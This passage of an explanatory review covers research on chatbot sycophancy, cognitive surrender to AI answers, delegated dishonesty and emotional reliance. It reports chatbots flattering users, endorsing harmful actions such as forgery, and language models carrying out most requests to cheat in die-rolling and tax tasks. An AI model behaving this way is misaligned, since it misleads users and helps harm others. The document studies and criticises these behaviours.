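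The prosecutor can choose what kind of investigation to run but must report its result honestly. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with an incriminating result then has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 people, half of them innocent, despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

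The comparison shows that someone can understand a persuader's strategy and still act as the persuader wants, but it is loose. Kamenica (2019) notes that the theory assumes the persuader has an unusual power to commit to a strategy in advance, and a chatbot doesn't do this. The simulated chatbot also has no preferred verdict and supports whatever the user said last. And the judge is no worse off for listening, because acquitting everyone would also have produced the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100.

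The simulations leave out much of what happens in real conversations. The simulated user considers a single yes-or-no question, hears only from the chatbot and can't check anything. She also treats every answer as fresh evidence, whereas a real person might notice repetition. All this probably makes spirals look more likely than they are. But the simulations could also make spirals look less likely than they are, because the user has no wish to believe either side, gets no pleasure from agreement, and doesn't lose sleep or withdraw from friends who might disagree.

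Real chat logs from people with delusions provide some evidence of a loop in which the user and the chatbot influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a statistical model of this loop fitted the logs better than one in which the chatbot has no effect on the user.

### Asking instead of telling

In these models, the trouble starts when the user states an opinion. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how much the wording of a message affects sycophancy. They began with 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They then rewrote each question in ten other ways, including:

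- a plain statement ("Couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds")
- a belief ("I believe that...")
- a conviction ("I am convinced that...")
- a belief or conviction in the third person ("The user believes that...")

The rest were negative versions of these. The researchers sent all 440 messages to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten times each. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored the replies from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy, such as flattery or avoiding disagreement.

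Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to other messages scored 24 percentage points higher. Among those other messages, plain statements produced the least sycophancy. Adding "I believe" caused the biggest increase, and replacing it with "I am convinced" added only a little more. First-person wording also produced somewhat more sycophancy than third-person wording.

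GPT-4o was considerably more sycophantic than the two newer models. All three tended to be more sycophantic about hobbies and relationships than about medicine or mental health, so the woman's question about her colleague falls into one of the worse categories.

Dubois and colleagues next tried to reduce sycophancy without relying on users to change their wording. Telling the model to answer "without being sycophantic" helped. Telling it to rewrite the message as a question before answering reduced sycophancy about 1.6 times as much, on the scale of their statistical analysis. Having a separate model rewrite the message, so that the answering model saw only the question, reduced it 2.7 times as much. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had only a small effect, less than that of the direct instruction.

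Questions have an advantage on this measure because a neutral question contains no opinion for the model to agree with or flatter. Part of the gap therefore reflects how the researchers defined sycophancy. The questions also had no clear right answers, so the study can't show that the replies became more accurate. The researchers tested only single replies to artificial messages, and most scores were low, with a median of 1 out of 15.

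The questions they tested were also neutral, unlike many that people ask. The woman reveals her opinion if she asks, "I should say something, shouldn't I?", and she assumes her colleague stole credit if she asks, "Why do people steal credit at work?" She could ask instead, "Should I talk to him about the presentation?", which gives the chatbot less to agree with. But the chatbot still wouldn't know that he thanked her at the end of the meeting if she left that out.

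## Why do people prefer systems that flatter them?

People enjoy praise from a computer even when they know it means nothing. In Fogg and Nass's *Silicon sycophants* (1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or plain feedback. The flattery group knew that the praise had nothing to do with the quality of their work, but they still felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than the people who got plain feedback. They reacted much like the people who got sincere praise.

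The experiment had about 14 people per group, so it is weak evidence on its own, and Nass's finding about politeness to computers failed to replicate. But much larger experiments with chatbots also show that people like praise and agreement.

Flattery appeals to people partly because they want to see themselves as capable, fair and decent, and want others to see them that way too. Sincere praise also satisfies this wish, but unlike flattery, it gives people information about their work.

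### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how often chatbots approve of what users have done or plan to do. The paper calls the broader tendency to affirm a user's actions, perspective or self-image *social sycophancy*. A chatbot can do this while contradicting the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers that she did what was right for her.

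The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where readers had blamed the writer. The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

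On the advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The models also sided with the writers of 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. The paper's headline figure is that AI models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, but this seems to be an average gap in percentage points, not a relative increase.

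The rates for advice questions and harmful actions exclude replies that took no clear side. The typical model's 47% rate for harmful actions was based on only 1,432 replies, so the model apparently endorsed about a tenth of all the harmful statements, which is still a lot of approval for things like forgery.

The study's human judges may also have been the wrong comparison. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, argues that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people treat each other in ordinary life, and that people flatter each other too. A close friend might well take the woman's side without asking many questions.

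In a published response, Cheng and colleagues argued that the right comparison depends on the role people give the AI. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because people often treat AI as a neutral outsider. Paid online workers and Reddit readers gave similar verdicts, but nobody knows whether close friends would have been more or less critical.

When a chatbot agrees so readily, its agreement gives users little information. Suppose the woman is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that the chatbot sides with 95% of users who are right (an invented figure) and 51% of those who are wrong. Its agreement raises the chance that she is right from 50% to only 65%, while its disagreement lowers that chance to 9%. She should therefore give much more weight to an objection from this chatbot than to its support.

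### How agreement affects a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts based on Reddit posts, without knowing that readers had blamed the writer. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their imagined actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions.

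The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after endorsement than after criticism, on seven-point scales:

| Rating | Imagined conflicts, first experiment | Imagined conflicts, second experiment | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
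| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the real conflicts, endorsement made people feel about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. These effects were smaller than in the imagined conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about their own conflicts. The ratings measure intentions, but the researchers also looked at what participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had been criticised, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been endorsed.

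One possible reason is that the endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. The woman whose colleague presented her work might feel less sure of herself if the chatbot asked whether he knew she had wanted to present.

The experiments had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people more self-righteous and how much from criticism making them humbler. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

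Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one of their studies, 1,099 people used either this chatbot or a sycophantic one to think through conflicts with other people. After one conversation, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. The two teams measured different things, but the result suggests that missing out on criticism accounts for a good part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found.

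The effects held up when Cheng and colleagues controlled for demographics, personality and familiarity with AI. None of the traits they measured changed how much endorsement increased trust or the wish to return. Endorsement did have a larger effect on people's judgment of the conflict if they saw the adviser as more objective or had a positive view of AI, though the second result came from only one experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with few social ties, agreeable people and those who trusted AI advice were no more affected than others. Studies of this size can still miss modest differences.

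A warm, human-like reply affected people's judgment of the conflict about as much as a neutral, machine-like one. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more and rated the reply more highly, but endorsement affected their judgment just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

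### Why people trust a chatbot that agrees

Even people who aren't vain have reason to trust an adviser more when the adviser agrees with them. Suppose someone is 80% sure she is in the right and doesn't know whether her adviser is good (correct 90% of the time) or useless (correct half the time). A good adviser would agree with her 74% of the time and a useless one 50% of the time. If she initially thought both equally likely, agreement should raise her estimate of the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to about 60%. Some of the extra trust in the experiments could come from this reasoning, which misleads people when the adviser would have agreed whatever the facts were.

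But this can't explain why Fogg and Nass's participants enjoyed praise they knew was meaningless. It also doesn't fit the reasons people give for choosing a flattering chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's views. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeing version, compared with the roughly one-third expected by chance.

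People who chose the agreeing version were especially likely to say that it had understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and less likely than those who chose the challenging version to say that it gave the most objective advice. Many people therefore seem to want a chatbot that makes them feel understood, even if another one would be more objective. But nearly half chose one of the other versions, and everyone had only three exchanges with each version.

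People don't necessarily go to a chatbot looking for flattery. In another study, people considered emotional support and recognition of their strengths much less important when they imagined talking to an AI than when they imagined talking to someone close to them. Yet when people discussed a problem with a chatbot, they felt that a sycophantic version gave them more of both than a neutral one did. They noticed no difference in the practical advice.

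Obvious flattery can backfire, however. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, a study of 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025) found that sycophancy made an already friendly chatbot seem less authentic, which lowered trust. Similarly, in one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, endorsement increased trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply was warm and human-like. Flattery may therefore be more convincing in a cool, professional tone, because it sounds impartial.

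Many people mistake flattery for an honest assessment. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to Stanford (2026), people rated the endorsing and critical chatbots as equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise how the flattery affects them.

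### Facts change beliefs, validation gives pleasure

People may enjoy one part of a flattering reply but change their minds because of another. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, mostly by having them discuss a political issue with a chatbot.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment that assigned 1,083 Americans to one of four groups. Three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate people's views in one group and question them in another, and gave it no special instructions in the third. The fourth group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. A second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

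Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. People still preferred the sycophantic chatbots and saw them as unbiased. They saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased, even though the researchers had told both kinds to take a side. Pronin's account of the bias blind spot would predict these perceptions of bias.

The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some of the 1,183 participants talked to chatbots that gave facts for or against their view, and others talked to chatbots that validated or disagreed with them without giving facts. The one-sided facts were the main cause of the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot that stopped complimenting users but still selected evidence to suit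 them might therefore be less pleasant without being much less misleading.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Biased information strongly affected people's attitudes, while a sycophantic tone had a smaller effect. Information and tone are harder to separate in a personal conflict, where the chatbot has few facts beyond what the user has told it. If it tells the woman that her anger is justified, she may treat that approval as evidence that her colleague did wrong.

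Sycophantic advice doesn't always reinforce what people already think. Human Progress quotes the summary of an experiment in which 1,500 people made 30 kinds of decisions from economics and other social sciences. The AI model flattered them and mostly offered points that supported their initial leanings. Yet on average its advice moved them away from those leanings, which most of the experts surveyed had not predicted. Perhaps people had already thought of the supporting points, and only the few opposing ones were new to them.

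The evidence on self-image is also mixed. Rathje and colleagues found that brief political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one over three weeks of conversations about personal problems, and found no clear difference in how people saw themselves. The boost may fade quickly, or it may depend on the subject of the conversation.

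### People who recognise flattery and want it anyway

Some users know that a chatbot is flattering them and are glad of it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on about 144,000 posts and comments written on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Many users had worked out that the praise was automatic by noticing that replies kept opening with compliments, or by proposing a bad business idea and seeing the chatbot approve it.

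The researchers estimated that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9.5% expressed serious concerns. These figures are rough because the researchers counted words, a method that can't reliably distinguish praise from sarcasm.

People who welcomed the validation were often dealing with trauma or a difficult relationship, had low self-esteem, or had few people to turn to. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or be less harsh on themselves, and a few said it had saved their lives. One commenter compared it to *unconditional positive regard*, the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting clients without judging them.

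There is a reasonable case for this kind of support. People who lack confidence may judge themselves too harshly, so praise that would mislead someone else could bring them closer to the truth. Distress can also make criticism hard to take in, and people may need to calm down before they can think about their own part in a conflict. If the woman has begun to doubt that the work was ever hers, encouragement might get her to open her files and check. Simanaitis (2026) reports in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* that, according to Meng, making chatbots less sycophantic could also make them seem less empathetic and less useful.

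But the evidence for these benefits comes mostly from people who chose to describe their experiences online, and nobody knows how they would have done with a kind but more candid chatbot. Other users described becoming dependent on the validation. They thought isolated people and those with mental health problems were most at risk, though these are largely the same people who say they benefit. One user believed in a project because ChatGPT kept praising it, then abandoned it after realising the praise was automatic. Noshin and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be therapeutic under professional supervision, but people using a chatbot alone don't have that supervision.

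Recognising flattery may also give people a false sense of security. One user had learned to skip the compliments and read only the content. If Rathje and colleagues are right, that user was skipping the enjoyable part of the reply but still reading the selected facts that do most to change beliefs.

In the best test of the benefits so far, a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either had regular conversations with one of three chatbots or had none. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after each conversation, and more understood by the chatbot, than those who used the neutral one. But they didn't feel more understood by other people or become more willing to admit they might be wrong. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with others.

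The researchers deliberately chose topics on which validation could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The participants were a cross-section of American adults, not people in crisis, so the study doesn't rule out that validation helps someone in acute distress.

### Telling support from sycophancy

Warmth is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is being sycophantic. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings separated sycophancy into three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery or eagerness to please) and excitement about the conversation. Readers tended to think well of excited chatbots and badly of obsequious ones, and had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. Chatbots that seemed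 more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic.

The scale measures how a chatbot comes across, not whether its agreement is justified. A chatbot that supports the user's viewpoint and doesn't question her assumptions scores higher for uncritical agreement, even when she is right.

It is more useful to distinguish accepting what a person feels from endorsing what she believes or plans to do. "That sounds humiliating, and it makes sense that you're angry" supports the woman without claiming to know what happened. "He stole your work, and you owe him nothing" judges the colleague based on one side of the story. Rogers's idea of acceptance covers only the first reply, since a therapist can accept a client fully without approving of everything the client does. The first reply also leaves room to ask what her colleague might say.

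Another difference is that justified support depends on the facts. In Fogg and Nass's experiment, sincere praise was supposed to reflect people's work, while flattery had no connection with it. Some of the Reddit users checked for this connection by pretending to be someone else. The woman could do the same by opening a new conversation and describing the meeting as her colleague might. A supportive chatbot could be kind in both conversations, but it shouldn't tell her that he was clearly wrong and then tell "him" that he did nothing wrong.

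## When do people let the machine judge for them?

Letting an AI system judge saves effort and can relieve a person of some responsibility. For example, a good way to test a chatbot's support in a conflict is to describe the conflict again from the other side, but that takes work, and a tired person may prefer to accept the first answer. In one set of experiments, people who consulted a chatbot accepted most of its wrong answers and felt more confident than people without it. But deferring isn't always a mistake, because the system's answer is often better informed than the person's own.

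Wanting to save effort is an ordinary motivation. If the woman whose colleague presented her work wants to know how her company handles complaints, reading a summary takes seconds, while reading the policy itself might take an hour. But an easy answer can also make it harder to notice that the answer needs checking. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a pattern called *metacognitive laziness*. People usually start checking their thinking when a problem feels difficult, and an instant, fluent answer removes that feeling.

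Responsibility works differently. If the woman confronts her colleague and it goes badly, she can tell herself that the chatbot recommended it.

### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists measure how far advice moves someone's estimate with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the woman guesses that a formal complaint would take 20 days. A chatbot answers 60, and she changes her estimate to 50. The weight is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way towards the advice. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored it, and 1 that she adopted it completely.

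The number doesn't show whether she was right to move that far, which depends on how accurate she and the chatbot are. If their errors are unrelated, and neither of them tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is:

(her typical error)² / ((her typical error)² + (the chatbot's typical error)²)

If she is typically off by 20 days and the chatbot by 10, the best weight for the chatbot's estimate is 400 / 500 = 0.8, so the weight she gave it was nearly right. If the chatbot is typically off by 40 days, the best weight is 0.2, and she trusted it far too much.

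Early research found people trusting automated systems either too much or too little. In 1996, Mosier and Skitka described *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to miss a problem because no alarm went off, or to follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported *algorithm aversion*, finding that people often stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found *algorithm appreciation*, a preference for an algorithm's judgment over a person's in structured tasks.

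The last two findings are compatible if people start out willing to trust an algorithm and trust it less after they see it fail. A chatbot's mistakes are often hard to spot, so its users may rarely notice the failures that would lower their trust.

### Puzzles with planted wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people respond when a chatbot is wrong and nobody points it out. They were looking for *cognitive surrender*, or adopting an AI system's answer as one's own judgment with little or no checking. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand over a defined part of a task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but stay in charge of the reasoning.

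Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

The first experiment had 359 participants, and about two thirds of them could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, which were chosen at random. It always included a short explanation.

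| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, with the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, with the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% figure makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was, because people often make the planted mistakes on their own. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, they lost about 27 correct answers for every 100 consultations in which it gave a wrong answer, and gained about 46 for every 100 in which it gave a right one.

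It is also hard to tell surrender from honest error. Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, people who consulted the AI and got a wrong answer followed it 73% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. Shaw and Nave counted everyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, but some of these people may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

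More worryingly, people with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't clearly less confident.

AI advice may also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people earned money for accuracy. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the effect of a mostly reliable system remains unknown.

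Outside the laboratory, it can be hard for researchers to detect when people surrender their judgment to AI. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described giving up their judgment over what the AI was doing, and the emotional strain of doing so. They described this in focus groups and open-ended answers, but the fixed-choice survey questions did not capture it.

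### Time pressure, money and feedback

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy without the chatbot fell from 47% to 33%, but those with a deadline consulted the chatbot slightly less often than the others (50% of the time, compared with 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often. Being rushed might tempt people to save effort by relying on the chatbot, but the time it takes to type a question may have offset this.

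In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they hadn't just become suspicious of everything.

| Condition | Correct, no bonus or feedback | Correct, bonus and feedback |
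|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot with the right answer | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot with the wrong answer | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The bonus and feedback helped people in every row, including when they worked alone. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered the motivated group's score by about 19 percentage points and the other group's by about 12, compared with having no chatbot. This suggests that motivation made people better at the puzzles without making wrong advice less harmful. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback.

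Personal traits also made a difference. Using data from all three experiments, Shaw and Nave compared people who followed a wrong answer with those who corrected it. The odds of following it were about four times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI. A higher need for cognition (the enjoyment of effortful thought) roughly halved the odds, and higher scores on a short intelligence test cut them by almost two thirds. People who do well on such tests may be better at these puzzles, and so more likely to spot the mistake. In the second experiment taken alone, only trust clearly predicted whether people followed the chatbot.

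### Misjudging one's own performance

People who rely on a chatbot also need to know how well they are doing with its help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans worked on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They had to send GPT-4o at least one message about each problem. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. In an earlier study, people without AI had averaged 9.5 on the same problems.

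The participants misjudged the chatbot as well as themselves. They thought it would solve 17.7 problems on its own, but it averaged 13.7. Anyone who believed the higher figure and mostly copied the chatbot's answers had good reason to expect a high score. In written comments, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

A second study makes it doubtful that AI caused the overconfidence. This time, the researchers promised people a bonus for estimating their scores accurately and included a group without AI:

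| Group | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

AI raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount, so they were overconfident to a similar degree with and without it. AI also didn't make them worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. People were more confident in a right answer than in one of their own wrong answers about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without it, where guessing would give 50%.

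Overconfidence also depends on the task. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average they underestimated their scores by half a question to one question, with no clear difference between those who had used AI and those who hadn't.

In two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, people who said they understood AI better judged their own performance less accurately. The link was weak in both studies, with a correlation of about 0.2. People whose self-rated technical understanding was one standard deviation above average didn't solve more problems, but they overestimated their score by roughly 0.7 of a question more than the average person did.

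The researchers asked people to rate their own knowledge, so the finding may be weak evidence about actual expertise. People who overrate their understanding of AI may well overrate their test scores too. Self-rated practical skill with AI was not clearly linked to overestimation. The studies suggest that feeling knowledgeable about AI doesn't protect people from overconfidence, but they provide no evidence that learning about AI causes it.

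### Letting the machine do the cheating

Responsibility matters most when someone stands to gain from a bad act. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people roll a die ten times in private and report the results. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, so lying paid. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it:

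| How people reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reporting the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Telling the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Choosing example data for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The figures were almost the same in a second experiment in which people could choose whether to delegate. About half of them did.

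Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who tells a machine to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1 has to spell out the lie. If they can instead turn a dial towards profit, they can leave the details to the machine and benefit from cheating without explicitly asking for it.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates how many people set out to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who picked at random would have had a 14% chance of being classed as honest. However, the main pattern held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers people reported instead of these categories. It is less certain that guilt explains this pattern, because they found nothing clear in people's answers about their moral emotions.

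Chatbot users give instructions in ordinary language, which falls somewhere between a rule and a dial. When 390 people wrote such instructions for the die task, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating. They didn't clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from human assistants.

But human assistants carried out only about 25 to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of them in the die task and about 60% in a tax evasion task. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. A human assistant who objects also gives the person a chance to reconsider, which a compliant machine doesn't.

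The woman could face a similar temptation if her colleague wrote three of the slides. She might hesitate to tell a chatbot, "Say that I wrote everything," but asking it to "make the strongest possible case that this was my work" feels more respectable and could produce nearly the same email.

After trying the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that delegation can make people more cooperative when a group faces a shared danger, so it doesn't always make them behave worse. Because these experiments studied delegated actions, they provide only indirect evidence that people follow *advice* to avoid blame.

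### When deferring is the better choice

A serious objection to this concern is that deferring to a more accurate adviser is rational. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender "is not inherently irrational". Current AI systems are more accurate than most people on a wide range of factual and reasoning questions, and the participants in the puzzle experiments had no particular reason to expect the chatbot to be wrong half the time.

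Even that chatbot helped on average. If it gives the right answer to half of the puzzles, people with access to it solve (71.0 + 31.5) / 2 = 51.3% of them, compared with 45.8% without it. If p is the share of puzzles that the chatbot gets right, access to it helps when:

71.0 × p + 31.5 × (1 − p) > 45.8

This is true whenever the chatbot is right more than 36% of the time, assuming people keep using it in the same way. The threshold is low because they would have got many of the puzzles wrong on their own. It rises to about 53% for the group with bonuses and feedback, who got more puzzles right on their own.

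The results from Fernandes and colleagues also support the objection. In both studies, people working with ChatGPT scored slightly lower on average than ChatGPT did alone, so they would have done a little better by copying its every answer.

Deferring on everything still isn't the best policy if the system has weak spots and the user knows where they are. Suppose the woman has 100 questions, of which 80 are about employment law and 20 about how things work in her office. The chatbot answers 95% of the legal questions correctly but only 40% of those about the office. She would get 65% and 80% right. These figures are invented, but they show what knowing the weak spots is worth:

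| Strategy | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always use her own judgment | 68 |
| Always accept the chatbot's answer | 84 |
| Overrule it on 20 questions picked at random | about 81 |
| Overrule it only on questions about the office | 92 |

Overruling the chatbot at random is worse than always deferring to it, so scepticism helps a user only if she doubts the answers that are wrong, which can be hard to spot. The mistakes planted in the puzzle experiments were ones that people tend to make themselves, and a user is unlikely to catch an error that matches her own intuition. A chatbot that tends to agree with what she has already said creates the same problem.

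Checking also takes time. If checking an answer takes ten minutes and finds a mistake in one answer out of 50, each mistake takes more than eight hours to find on average. That would be reasonable before resigning from a job but far too long for a restaurant recommendation. Design features that force people to think first also take up time on every question, including the trivial ones.

These calculations treat each answer separately, but habitually deferring to AI can change what a person can judge later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained. It notes that calculators and search engines greatly increased efficiency without a comparable loss. Shaw and Nave cite a study in which doctors who had used AI during endoscopies became worse at detecting problems without it. Someone who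 loses a skill this way is also less able to notice when the system is wrong.

The calculations also assume that each question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. That is true of "How long do I have to file a complaint?" but only partly true of "Should I confront him?" The chatbot may be better than the woman at predicting how managers usually react, but the answer also depends on how much she cares about getting credit and how much tension she is willing to live with.

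She could be wrong about those things too, since people don't always know what they want, and a chatbot's questions might help her work it out. But when she asks about a legal deadline, she can check the chatbot's answer against the company's policy and learn over time how often it is right. She can't build a similar record of how often it is right about what should matter to her.

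## When does a need for company or comfort make people vulnerable?

People who need company or comfort are most vulnerable when a chatbot starts to replace their other sources of it. Talking to a chatbot can lift someone's mood or ease loneliness for a while, but a month-long trial found that warmer chatbots brought no lasting psychological benefit. Heavy users tend to be lonelier, though nobody knows how much of their loneliness the chatbots cause.

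### What people ask for when they are upset

Distress changes what a person wants from an answer. On an ordinary day, the woman whose colleague presented her work might ask a chatbot what her options are. If she is lonely, she may mostly want someone to talk to. If she is anxious, she may ask three times whether her manager will be angry, and stop only when the answer is no. Long after friends have stopped asking, a grieving person may still want to talk about the person who died. In a crisis, people may want someone else to decide for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe people who asked Claude questions such as "should I shower or eat first".

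Chatbots suit a need for company or comfort because they answer at any hour and don't lose patience. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, a 2026 study of young adults with AI partners, one participant said the AI "never gets tired of trying to understand me".

People also expect a chatbot not to judge them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,951 people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to share it with an AI or a human stranger. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, depending on the study. On average, participants expected a human to be more supportive but also more judgmental, and both expectations strongly predicted their choice.

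In two of the studies, people were then randomly assigned to talk to either an AI or a person for five minutes. They rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had already wanted to talk to an AI. But the conversation affected people's next choice, whatever they had wanted at first. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70% would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The human alternative was always a stranger, so the result may not hold for a choice between a chatbot and a friend.

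Many people already use chatbots for company or comfort. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

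### What counts as emotional reliance

*Emotional reliance* means depending on an AI system for comfort or company so much that it displaces other support. A woman might be emotionally reliant on a chatbot if she stopped calling her sister because the chatbot was easier to talk to, but not just because she complains to it after a bad day.

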